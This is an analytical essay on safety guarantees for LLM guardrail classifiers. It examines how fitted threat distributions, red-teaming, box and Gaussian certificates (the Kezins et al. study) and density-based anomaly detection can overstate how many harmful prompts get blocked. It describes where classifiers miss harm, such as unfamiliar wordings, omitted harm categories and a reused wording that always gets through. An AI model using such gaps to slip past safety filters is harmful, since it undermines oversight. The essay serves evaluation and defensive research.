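# Safety guarantees that depend on a learned model of the threat distribution

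## What it means to guarantee safety over a distribution of threats

A distributional safety guarantee is a claim that a safeguard stops a harmful input with probability at least p. This probability depends on a distribution, which describes which harmful inputs arrive and how often. Nobody knows that distribution for an AI system in public use, so people estimate it from examples or write a substitute by hand, then compute p from the result. Even if they compute p correctly, the guarantee can fail in use because real harmful inputs arrive in different proportions or include kinds that the assumed distribution omits.

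P is the threat distribution, the probabilities with which different harmful inputs or behaviours actually occur in use. Q is the fitted distribution, the estimate or hand-made stand-in used to compute the guarantee. Any difference between Q and P is misspecification, including the omission of an entire kind of harm from Q.

### Guardrail classifiers and the limits of testing

The safeguard is usually a guardrail classifier, a model that runs alongside a large language model, scores prompts or outputs for harm, and blocks those above a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a version that Anthropic built to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier scores the prompt, then scores the reply in small batches as the language model generates it, using the conversation so far as context. The system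 has two stages to save compute. The first classifier screens every exchange and passes those it flags to a second, which is more accurate but uses more compute. The second classifier's score decides whether the user gets a refusal.

The operator has to choose the threshold. Lowering it reduces the miss rate (the probability that a harmful input gets through) but raises the false alarm rate (the probability that the system blocks a safe input). The false alarm rate is fairly easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in the background on production traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while the previous generation had refused 0.38%. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so the final system's false alarm rate is unlikely to be much above 0.05%.

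The miss rate is harder to estimate. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, and the people who send them change their approach when one fails. Developers therefore use red-teaming, in which they ask people to attack the system and record which attacks succeed. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the final system, no participant found an attack that got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme had also failed to break an earlier two-stage version, but experts outside the programme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

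That episode illustrates a general limit of red-teaming. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming shows that the attacks people tried do not work, but not whether others would. Guardrails can perform much worse on new prompts than on familiar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. The model with the highest overall accuracy scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects that the training data included benchmark prompts, in which case the higher score partly reflects memorization.

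Companies now base release decisions on such classifiers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anyone who sets a standard for a classifier has to say what misuse may get through, and claims about that vary considerably in strength.

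### Worst-case claims, average-case claims and confidence

A worst-case claim is that the classifier's score exceeds the threshold for every input in a set S. It does not matter how often an input occurs or who picks it, and a single counterexample refutes the claim. In research on image classifiers, the standard S is all images that differ from a given image by at most some small amount per pixel. Text has no agreed equivalent, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. Kezins and colleagues name the lack of a standard set for text as one of two obstacles to proofs about guardrail classifiers. The other is that the standard proof techniques give bounds too loose to be useful on models as deep as modern language models.

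An average-case claim covers a distribution: if x comes from Q, the classifier's score exceeds the threshold with probability at least p. The classifier may miss some inputs, as long as their total probability under Q is at most 1 − p. Computer scientists have long worked with such claims, and *Distributional Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2020) sets out their strengths and weaknesses. One of its examples is QuickSort, which sorts a list by picking one element, splitting the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeating the procedure on each part. If it always picks the first element, it takes roughly 25 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order, but about 500 billion if the items are already in order. The average-case theorem correctly implies that QuickSort is fast when every order is equally likely, but in practice people often run sorting programs on lists that are already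 sorted.

Roughgarden advises trusting an average-case analysis where there is plenty of recent and representative data about the inputs. Without such data, a design can "overfit" to the assumed distribution, and its guarantee may not hold if the assumption is wrong. There is still a case for average-case claims, because training a classifier against the worst possible change to each input can make it overly conservative and less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes requiring robustness to most changes instead of all of them, though defining "most" still requires a distribution over those changes.

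Often nobody can calculate the probability p directly, because the system is too complicated or the model's owner keeps its inner workings private. Testers then draw a sample from Q and make the average-case claim with a stated statistical confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the required sample size. If 299 independent prompts from Q produce no failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate over Q is below 1%, since a system that fails 1% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of passing all 299. The 95% confidence level accounts for the chance that a random sample contains unusually few failures, which is separate from the 1% limit on how often inputs from Q cause one.

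Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs, so that a tester who tries a million random ones has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it much sooner.

A larger sample makes the estimate over Q more precise but does not bring Q closer to P. Kaur therefore lists sample size and resemblance to real use as separate conditions, and also requires that good results carry over to prompts outside the test. A laboratory can spend money to get a large enough sample, but it has to know something about P to make that sample resemble real use.

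### Threat models and threat distributions

Security researchers use a similar phrase, "threat model", for something else. Carlini and colleagues define it as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the defence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, organises its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems along the same lines. A threat model might assume an outsider who can send any text to a chatbot and see its replies, but has no access to the model's internal numbers.

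A threat model specifies which inputs are possible, but not how often, if ever, attackers will send each one. A threat distribution adds those frequencies. Two chatbots can share a threat model but face different threat distributions because one serves schoolchildren and the other serves chemists.

The threat model still matters for estimating P, because P depends largely on people's decisions. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, contrast an earthquake, which strikes at random, with an attacker who chooses a target after seeing how the defender has allocated resources. Seismologists can get a usable frequency by counting past earthquakes, but counting past attacks gives only the frequencies that held under past defences. An adaptive adversary, who chooses inputs after learning something about the defence, may change those frequencies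 as soon as the defence changes.

### Where a fitted distribution enters

Most ways of fitting a distribution to text begin by turning the text into numbers. Inside a classifier, each prompt becomes a representation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Density is the probability per unit of volume at such a point, and its value depends on the coordinates used. Suppose a cube's side is equally likely to be any length between zero and one metre. The density of the side length is then constant, but the density of the cube's volume is highest near zero, even though both describe the same cubes. Saying that a prompt has high density therefore means little unless the coordinates are specified.

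The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives any probability. If Q gives no probability to some kind of request, a guarantee computed on Q doesn't cover it. The support of a bell curve includes every point, but the curve can give points far from its center so little probability that they have no effect on the result.

Researchers use fitted distributions in safety guarantees in three ways. One is to fit a density to known harmful inputs and compute how much of it falls on the blocked side of the threshold. Kezins and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the representations of 10,000 toxic prompts. The result is a certificate, a proved statement about a system's behaviour over a stated set or distribution of inputs. Their examples are all of toxic language, so the certificate does not extend to other harms, and they mention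 weapons, privacy violations and self-harm as missing.

Another approach is to model safe use, because examples of it are much easier to find than examples of serious misuse. A developer can fit a density to safe inputs, or to the outputs that a system with a narrow job is permitted to produce, and treat anything improbable as suspect. Q is then an estimate of normal use, and misspecifying it causes different errors. A legitimate but novel request gets a low probability and sets off a false alarm, while a harmful request in everyday wording may get a high probability and pass.

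The remaining use of Q is to generate test prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language in which a tester specifies a distribution of prompts, including how likely each ingredient is, and a program then draws independent samples from it. A typical claim in this framework is that a system responds safely with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. Here the tester chooses Q, and the procedure does not require it to match what users send.

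Some methods work directly from past cases instead of specifying a probability density. They need a weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases (the past examples used to set the threshold) together with future cases would not change their joint probabilities. Cards drawn from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, since drawing an ace makes another ace less likely. If last year's and this year's harmful prompts are exchangeable, a threshold that caught 95% of last year's can be expected to catch about 95% of this year's. The argument no longer applies if attackers have since changed their methods, because the order of the cases then matters.

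### A worked example

Suppose harmful requests come in three kinds. In the fitted distribution, 90% are for abusive messages, 9% for help with fraud and 1% for help with a weapon. These percentages and the catch rates in the table are invented.

| Kind of request | Weight in Q | Catch rate | Caught (share of all harmful requests) | Missed (share of all harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 0.90 | 99.9% | 0.8991 | 0.0009 |
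| Fraud | 0.09 | 99% | 0.0891 | 0.0009 |
| Weapons | 0.01 | 30% | 0.0030 | 0.0070 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.9912 | 0.0088 |

The 99.1% guarantee is correct for Q, and a manager who saw only that figure would probably be satisfied. But weapon requests, which make up 1% of the total, account for about 80% of the misses.

Now suppose every harmful request is for help with a weapon. The catch rate falls to 30%, and the miss rate rises from 0.88% to 70%, about eighty times as high, even though the classifier gives each prompt the same score as before and applies the same threshold. A partial shift also lowers the catch rate. If weapon requests rise from 1% to 10% of the total and abusive messages fall to 81%, it is 92.8%.

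If the catch rate within each kind stays fixed, no mixture of the three kinds can bring the overall catch rate below 30%. But the 30% is an average over many sorts of weapon requests. Someone who has found a wording that gets through can send it repeatedly, and the catch rate against that person is zero. An average-case guarantee of 99.1% is compatible with both the 30% rate and the zero rate.

Sampling would not easily reveal the problem either. A set of 299 test prompts from this Q contains about three weapon requests, too few to learn much from about how the classifier handles them. If the person who fitted Q had never seen a weapon request, the remaining weights would be about 0.909 and 0.091, and the guarantee would rise to 99.8% because Q left out the requests that the classifier handles worst.

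## Fitting a density to known harmful prompts and certifying a classifier against it

The worked example took each catch rate as given, but a real classifier's catch rates must be calculated. Kezins and colleagues did this for three classifiers of toxic language. They fitted a region or a density to the representations of known harmful prompts, then used the classifier's formula to calculate whether, or how often, a point drawn from that region or density would score above the blocking threshold.

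They built the classifiers from three existing language models: BERT, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. They trained all three on AEGIS 2.0, a general dataset of AI safety examples, and took the harmful prompts for the certificates from a different dataset, ToxiGen.

### The part of the classifier that the proof covers

Each classifier has two parts. A transformer, the deep network that makes up nearly all of the model, turns a text into its representation, the d numbers x₁ to x_d. The smallest versions of BERT and GPT-2 in common use produce 768 numbers and Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096. A final layer, the classification head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant b:

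z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The head then converts the pre-activation z into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This function always increases with z, so the score exceeds a threshold τ exactly when z exceeds t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For example, τ = 0.5 gives t = 0, and τ = 0.8 gives t ≈ 1.39.

Kezins and colleagues prove properties of the head only. They treat the transformer as fixed, run the harmful prompts through it, and work with the points it outputs. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues had made the same compromise in *ANTONIO* (2023), where they wanted to prove that a chatbot would always recognise being asked whether it is a robot. The best verification tools of the time could handle networks of a few hundred thousand nodes, while the base version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, so the team verified a small classifier on top of the transformer.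 The heads that Kezins and colleagues use are simpler still, with a single linear layer, so a proof about one takes only a few lines of algebra.

### The harmful prompts

ToxiGen is a collection of 274,186 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. To make it, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gathered example sentences about each group, some hateful and some benign, and gave GPT-3 random selections of them to continue. About half of the statements came from hateful examples. About 98% of the full collection contains no slurs or swearwords, which makes the hateful statements hard for a classifier to spot.

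Kezins and colleagues used 10,000 harmful records and 100 benign ones. The harmful records are probably less varied than might be expected from so many. Each of the two printed in the paper is a list of hateful statements about one group, followed by a model's continuation. The lists match the dataset's "prompt" field, which *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as statement prefixes designed to elicit toxic completions. Hartvigsen and colleagues collected 20 to 50 example sentences per group. If the sets of hateful sentences are about that size and all the records have this form, the 10,000 records recombine between 260 and 650 sentences. A distribution fitted to these records describes such lists, but few people who want a chatbot to produce abuse are likely to start by pasting one in.

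The labels are also noisy. ToxiGen labels a statement as toxic if the examples that prompted it were toxic, regardless of what GPT-3 then wrote. When Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate continuations of 62 toxic prompts, the raters agreed with the label for 67.7% of the ordinary continuations, but only 40.3% of those from a second method that steers GPT-3 towards text that a toxicity classifier rates as non-toxic. In one of the two records that Kezins and colleagues print, the examples are plainly hateful but the continuation is about local news articles. A low score on that record is a miss if the classifier should judge the prompt, but arguably correct if it should judge the continuation.

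### Drawing a box around the points

Kezins and colleagues first tried a worst-case certificate, which encloses the harmful points in a region and proves that every point in the region scores above the threshold. The smallest enclosing region without dents or holes is the convex hull, but computing it is infeasible in so many dimensions. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computation grows with the number of points raised to the power of half the number of dimensions. *NLP Verification* and *ANTONIO* therefore use a hyper-rectangle, a box defined by only the lowest value l and the highest value u of the points along each axis.

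A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, far too many to check, but only one of them matters. Because z is a sum with a separate term for each coordinate, its minimum over the box comes from minimising each term on its own. If the weight is positive, the minimum is at the lower end of the range, and if the weight is negative, at the upper end:

z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b

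If z_min exceeds t, the classifier blocks every point in the box. Otherwise, the corner where the minimum occurs is a counterexample. The test is exact and needs only d small steps.

It is exact about the box, however, and a box can include a lot of space where no prompt lies. For example, a head might have two features, weights 2 and −1, and b = −1, with three harmful prompts at (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Their pre-activations are 1, 2 and 3, so with t = 0 the classifier blocks all three. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 on the first axis and from 0 to 2 on the second. Its worst corner is (1, 2), where z = −1, so the certificate fails even though none of the prompts lies at that corner.

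Turning the axes solves the problem in this example. The three points lie on a diagonal line, so if one axis runs along that line the box shrinks to the segment between the first and last points, and the lowest z on it is 1. For real data, Kezins and colleagues find suitable axes by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard calculation that identifies the directions in which a set of points varies most. The rotation introduces no error. If V is the rotation matrix, then VVᵀ is the identity, and

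wᵀx = wᵀVVᵀx = (Vᵀw)ᵀ(Vᵀx)

so rotating the weights along with the points leaves every score as it was. What changes is the set of points inside the box.

Even with rotation, every box Kezins and colleagues drew contained a counterexample. This held for all three classifiers at both thresholds they tried, whether they drew one box around all the points or separate boxes around clusters of them. Casadio and colleagues had the same problem in 2023, when boxes drawn simply around the data failed verification. They responded by drawing a small box around each sentence and its reworded versions, and retraining the classifier until it handled those boxes correctly. In their 2024 work, this retraining made more of the boxes provable. Kezins and colleagues audited their classifiers without retraining them.

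The proof was bound to fail for the single boxes, because a box drawn around every point has to contain the known prompts that the classifier scores too low. The lowest score among the 10,000 harmful records was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B, all below the thresholds. Running the classifier on those records would have found the same failures and shown which texts caused them.

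The boxes around clusters are harder to interpret. The clustering method sets isolated points aside as noise, so the low-scoring records may lie outside every cluster. The counterexample could then be an empty corner like (1, 2). Kezins and colleagues cite the low-scoring records as evidence that the counterexamples are not just products of the geometry, but that argument works for the clusters only if some of those records fall inside them.

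A box can also be too small to cover harmful prompts it wasn't built from. Kezins and colleagues built the regions from 9,900 harmful records and checked how many of the remaining 100 fell inside. A single box captured 83% of them for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Using several boxes raised the Llama figure to 28% at best. They attribute the low Llama figures to the larger model spreading its representations of harm over a wide, scattered area.

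The number of axes alone may explain much of the fall, though the paper does not calculate this. If 9,900 points set the range along an axis, another point from the same source has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside it, by being the new highest or lowest. Over 4,096 axes, a new point would fall outside the range on an average of 0.83 axes. If the axes were independent, 44% of new points would be inside the box. With 768 axes the figure is 86%, close to what GPT-2 showed. The remaining gap between 44% and 23% may reflect something about how Llama-3.1-8B represents harm.

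### Replacing the box with a probability

Since no box passed, Kezins and colleagues used the Gaussian mixture to make an average-case claim instead. They certified what they call coverage, the share of the mixture's probability on the blocked side of the threshold.

Component k of the mixture has a weight π_k, a centre μ_k and a covariance matrix C_k, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Any weighted sum of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so within each component z follows an ordinary one-dimensional bell curve. Its mean and variance are

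m_k = wᵀμ_k + b

s_k² = wᵀC_k w

The share of that curve above t is 1 − Φ((t − m_k)/s_k), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below a. Adding up the components by weight gives

certified share = π₁[1 − Φ((t − m₁)/s₁)] + … + π_K[1 − Φ((t − m_K)/s_K)]

Kezins and colleagues used a mixture with one component for BERT and three components each for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They used full covariance matrices for BERT and GPT-2. A full matrix for Llama-3.1-8B has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate well for each component from 10,000 prompts. They instead used diagonal matrices for that model, which keep the variance of each feature but set all correlations within a component to zero.

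They computed every certificate at two thresholds, both chosen using 100 harmful and 100 benign ToxiGen records. The "optimal" threshold is the one with the largest difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate on those records. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score that any of the 100 harmful records received, so it catches all of them. For Llama-3.1-8B the two thresholds are the same. The counts of blocked benign records in the table are calculated from the precision figures in the paper.

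| Classifier | Threshold | Certified share | Harmful records caught, of 100 | Benign records blocked, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, optimal | 0.48 | 0.55 | 86 | 6 |
| BERT, pessimistic | 0.13 | 1.00 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2, optimal | 0.37 | 0.90 | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2, pessimistic | 0.15 | 0.98 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

The high certified shares at the pessimistic thresholds come with many false alarms. BERT reaches 1.00 but blocks 59 of the 100 benign records, and GPT-2 reaches 0.98 but blocks 83. These benign records are a hard test because they mention the same minority groups as the hateful ones, and Hartvigsen and colleagues note that classifiers often flag such mentions by mistake. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would have a certified share of 1.00, so the certified share means little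 without a false alarm rate. For example, GPT-2 has a higher certified share than Llama, 0.90 against 0.80, but it blocked 25 benign records at that threshold while Llama blocked three.

### Where the certificate and the count disagree

The certified share and the share of harmful records caught should be close, since both concern prompts from the same dataset. For GPT-2, they are 0.90 and 85 of 100, an ordinary sampling difference. For BERT at the optimal threshold, they are much further apart, at 0.55 and 86 of 100.

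Kezins and colleagues interpret BERT's 0.55 as a weakness of the classifier, which spreads the scores of harmful prompts thinly on the safe side of the threshold. It could just as well be a weakness of the fit. If BERT's fitted bell curve were the true distribution of z and the 100 records were a random sample from it, the chance of a gap of 31 percentage points would be less than one in a hundred million. This calculation allows for Kezins and colleagues having chosen the threshold by looking at the same records. Either those 100 records differ systematically from the other harmful ones, or the bell curve describes the scores poorly.

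Llama-3.1-8B has the same discrepancy. Its fitted distribution puts 20% of harmful prompts below the threshold of 0.80, but none of the 100 test records fell below it. If 20% of harmful prompts scored that low, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be 0.8 to the power of 100, or about two in ten billion. In both cases the certificate is lower than the count, which is the safer direction for an error. But a method that can be 20 or 30 points too low has no obvious safeguard against being too high, and BERT's certificate at the pessimistic threshold may be too high.

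### What the bell curve adds to the data

The formula for the certified share uses the fitted density only through the means and variances of z, which is one number per prompt. The rest of the distribution's structure in 768 or 4,096 dimensions does not affect the result. Anyone who has the 10,000 prompts can compute z for each one and count how many exceed t.

For BERT, the fit uses one component and a full covariance matrix, so the standard way of fitting a Gaussian gives z exactly the mean and variance of the 10,000 values. The fit discards all other information about how the scores are distributed and assumes instead that they follow a bell curve. That assumption matters most in the lower tail, where the misses are.

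BERT's certified share of 1.00 must be rounded, because a bell curve gives some probability to every value. The true figure could be as low as 0.995, which would allow up to 50 misses among 10,000 prompts. BERT missed at least one known harmful record, since its lowest score on those records was 0.070 and the threshold was 0.13. (The scores of 0.002 and 0.003 belong to the other two classifiers.) A rounded 1.00 is compatible with a few misses, but Kezins and colleagues overstate the result when they call the coverage "perfect", because the threshold lets through a prompt used in the fit.

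Kezins and colleagues do not calculate how many misses there could be if the bell curve is wrong, but their rounded figures are enough for an estimate. BERT's thresholds of 0.48 and 0.13 correspond to z = −0.08 and z = −1.90. If 55% of a bell curve lies above −0.08, its mean is about 0.13 standard deviations above that point. If at least 99.5% of the curve also lies above −1.90, its mean is at least 2.58 standard deviations above −1.90. The distance between the two thresholds, 1.82, is therefore at least 2.45 standard deviations. After allowing for rounding, the standard deviation is at most about 0.75, and at that value the mean is about 0.01.

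Even if the distribution is not normal, its mean and standard deviation limit how much probability can lie far from the mean on one side. This limit is given by Cantelli's inequality (1928), which Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022) prove briefly in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*. Let Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and let v be positive. Whenever Z is at least v, (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²) is at least 1, and so is its square. The probability that Z is at least v therefore cannot exceed the average of that square, which is 1/(1 + v²). Replacing Z with −Z gives the same limit for the lower tail. At v = 2.58, the limit is about 13%.

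Ion and colleagues also prove that the limit is four ninths as large if the distribution has a single peak. The table compares these limits with two specific shapes, all with the mean and standard deviation derived above. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard example of a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution.

| Assumption about the shape of z | Share of harmful prompts missed at BERT's threshold of 0.13 |
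|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.5% |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 1.0% |
| Any distribution with a single peak | up to 5.8% |
| Any distribution at all | up to 13% |

So the same two numbers are consistent with a miss rate anywhere from almost zero to about 13% of harmful prompts. The distribution that produces the 13% rate gives 87% of prompts a score of about 0.57 and the rest a score of exactly 0.13. No real classifier behaves like that, but one that did would catch 87% of harmful prompts at the optimal threshold, which is far closer to the observed 86 of 100 than the bell curve's 55%. Real scores could well have a milder form of the same lopsidedness, with most prompts a little above the mean and a minority well below it.

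Limits of this kind are usually pessimistic. In *Minimax Probability Machine*, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues designed a linear classifier to have the best possible guarantee when only the mean and covariance of each class are known. On a standard breast cancer dataset, the guarantee was 84.4% and the classifier got 97.2% of test cases right. On a sonar dataset, the figures were 62.4% and 75.1%. The researchers also found that assuming the data are Gaussian raises the predicted success rate but doesn't change the classifier's boundary. The assumption has much the same effect for BERT.

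The guarantee in that work also assumes the mean and covariance are known, but in practice people estimate them from data. The journal version, *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002), adds a correction for errors in those estimates. The certificates for guardrail classifiers have no such correction, although with 10,000 prompts the error in estimating a single mean and variance for z should be small compared with the uncertainty about the tail.

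Whether activations have Gaussian tails seems to depend on the model. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) tests this for image classifiers by comparing their internal features with samples from a fitted Gaussian. In several models, including SwinV2-B and DeiT3, the features had much heavier tails than the Gaussian. In ViT-augreg, the lengths of the feature vectors roughly matched those of the Gaussian samples. One cannot assume that a toxicity classifier resembles ViT-augreg without checking its scores.

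We can check most of this directly from the scores, without assuming a bell curve. BERT's pessimistic threshold is the lowest of 100 harmful scores. If those 100 were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of harmful prompts from the same source score below it, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the 13% is very unlikely. Counting misses among all 10,000 prompts would give a much tighter figure, which could be reported with an exact (Clopper-Pearson) confidence interval. The main caveat is that records built from the same few hundred sentences are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula implies.

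Unlike a count, a fitted curve can estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear among 10,000 prompts. But that estimate depends on the part of the tail where there are no data to check the curve against.

### Correlations that a diagonal fit leaves out

The diagonal covariance matrices for Llama-3.1-8B bring in a separate error, which can occur even if every feature has a perfect bell curve. Suppose z is the sum of two features, each with variance 1, and that the two have a correlation of 0.9. Let the mean of z be 3 and let the classifier block anything above 0. The variance of z is

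1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8

so its standard deviation is 1.95, and 6.2% of harmful prompts fall below 0. A diagonal fit sets the correlation to zero. The variance becomes 2, the standard deviation 1.41, and the calculated miss rate 1.7%. The certificate would claim a certified share of 98.3% where the true figure is 93.8%.

With thousands of features, much weaker correlations can cause larger errors. If 4,096 features have equal weights and equal variances, and every pair has a correlation of just 0.01, the true variance of z is about 42 times what a diagonal fit would give, and the standard deviation is more than six times as large. Real weights have both signs, so many of these effects cancel, and the diagonal fit can also overestimate the variance. In the two-feature example, if one weight is 1 and the other −1, the true variance is only 0.2, and the diagonal fit makes the classifier look much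 worse than it is.

Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that a diagonal fit ignores correlations and may understate how widely harmful activations spread. The three components recover some of the lost correlation, because their centres can differ in several features at once, but not necessarily the part that affects z. For Llama-3.1-8B, the certified share was 0.80 but the classifier caught all 100 test records, so the error may have made the certified share too low.

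The problem is avoidable because the certificate does not need a description of the whole cloud of harmful points. Kezins and colleagues list the difficulty of fitting full covariance matrices to large models as a limitation of their method, but it is a limitation only for that description. The sample variance of the 10,000 values of z already includes the effect of every correlation, and computing it takes one pass through the data, however many features the model has.

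### What the certificate covers

A correct certified share would still apply only to prompts like the ones in the fit. Kezins and colleagues see no remedy for the kinds of harm missing from their examples except to collect examples of them. As in the worked example, the certified share does not fall when those kinds of harm are left out. Coverage is also partial for prompts about the 13 groups, and Hartvigsen and colleagues warn that their dataset does not include much of the toxic language that exists.

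Verifying only the head leaves a further gap, because the transformer determines where each prompt lands. A harmful request in unfamiliar wording may produce a point far from all 10,000 others, and a proof about the head can't rule this out. The head is only the last step of the calculation, and in a modern classifier nearly all the computation and probably most of the mistakes come earlier.

People also can't translate a certificate back into language. The transformer compresses a whole conversation into one point, and there is no way to recover a prompt from a counterexample. Most points correspond to no text. Casadio and colleagues (2024) call the mismatch between regions of the space and the meanings of sentences the "embedding gap", and found that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. A region can also include sentences with the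 wrong meaning. One built around ways of asking whether a chatbot is human might contain a sentence that asks whether the listener enjoys conversation, and a proof about that region would guarantee the wrong answer for it.

A fitted density puts less weight on empty space than a box does, because it is concentrated near real prompts. But the bell curve is continuous and prompts are discrete, so part of the certified share always comes from points that no user could produce.

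Kezins and colleagues nonetheless think the method offers something that red-teaming cannot. A fixed calculation produces the certificate from the model and the prompts, so an auditor can repeat it and get the same answer. The method requires no change to the classifier, and training and verifying all three classifiers took about four hours of GPU time. They also argue that it can expose weaknesses in a classifier that does well in ordinary tests. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ranked a harmful record above a benign one 99.4% of the time but failed every box test.

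The first of these benefits is real, but it does not depend on the bell curve. Counting how many of a published set of prompts score above a threshold is just as repeatable and takes even less computation. The argument about hidden weaknesses would be more convincing if the certificates had revealed a failure that the scores of the 10,000 prompts did not already show. A box that passed, however, would cover infinitely many points between the known prompts, including any new prompts that landed there. Neither red-teaming nor counting can support such a guarantee, but so far it has not been established for any of these classifiers.

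## Modelling safe inputs and flagging whatever looks unlikely

The alternative to fitting a density to harmful prompts is to fit one to safe inputs and block whatever is improbable under it. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994 for neural networks, which can go badly wrong on inputs unlike their training data. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the method. The user estimates the density p(x) of normal inputs, chooses a threshold λ, and treats x as an anomaly if

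p(x) ≤ λ

The threshold λ is typically set so that 95% of the safe data has a density above it. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, as long as future safe inputs come from the same distribution as the ones used to fit the model. It doesn't limit the miss rate, which is the share of harmful inputs that land where safe inputs are dense, and that share can't be estimated from safe data alone, however much is collected.

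### The threat distribution inside a density threshold

Suppose an operator will tolerate 5% false alarms and wants to catch as much harm as possible. Let p(x) be the density of safe inputs and h(x) the density of harmful ones. The best region to block is where h(x)/p(x) is largest, because blocking there catches the most harm per false alarm. Blocking wherever p(x) is low gives the same region if harmful inputs are spread evenly over the space, but otherwise it usually doesn't.

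Le Lan and Dinh point out that Bishop had already interpreted the method as a comparison with a uniform density. The user could choose a different reference distribution, but any choice is a guess at the threat distribution P. A uniform distribution is an implausible guess for text, because most of a representation space is empty and people who want help with fraud write sentences much like everyone else's.

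### House numbers that looked more likely than the training data

The method failed on images. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of things like frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Around 2018, researchers found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. A detector that flags inputs with low likelihood would have let the house numbers through.

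In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that the point of highest density is the wrong place to look for normal data. A Gaussian in d dimensions with standard deviation σ in every direction is densest at its mean, but nearly all its samples lie in a shell about σ√d from the mean, called the typical set. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and samples from a Gaussian with that many dimensions lie about 55 standard deviations from the mean. The density at the mean is e^1,536 times higher than in the shell, but samples almost never fall near the mean because the region around it has so little volume.

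Their test checks whether the likelihoods of a batch of M inputs are close to the usual value, instead of just high:

| (−log p(x₁) − … − log p(x_M))/M − H | ≤ ε

H is the entropy, estimated by averaging −log p(x) over the training data. ε is chosen so that 99% of batches drawn from held-out normal data pass the test. An input now fails if its likelihood is unusually high or unusually low.

With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten SVHN images, at a false alarm rate of 1%. It failed with a model trained on photographs of celebrities, which assigned almost exactly the same likelihoods to CIFAR images as to celebrity photographs, so no test based on likelihood could separate them. The need for batches is also a drawback for a guardrail, which usually has to judge one conversation at a time.

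Another repair, which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, compares two models:

S(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

The background model p₀ learns from perturbed copies of the normal data, and a low S(x) marks an anomaly. If plain, smooth images get high likelihoods from both models, the subtraction removes that advantage. But the choice of perturbation now affects what counts as anomalous.

### A perfect density is not enough

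One might blame these failures on poor density estimates. Le Lan and Dinh show that the problem would remain if p were exactly right, because density depends on the coordinates. If an invertible function f relabels each point x as z = f(x), the density of the new label is

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

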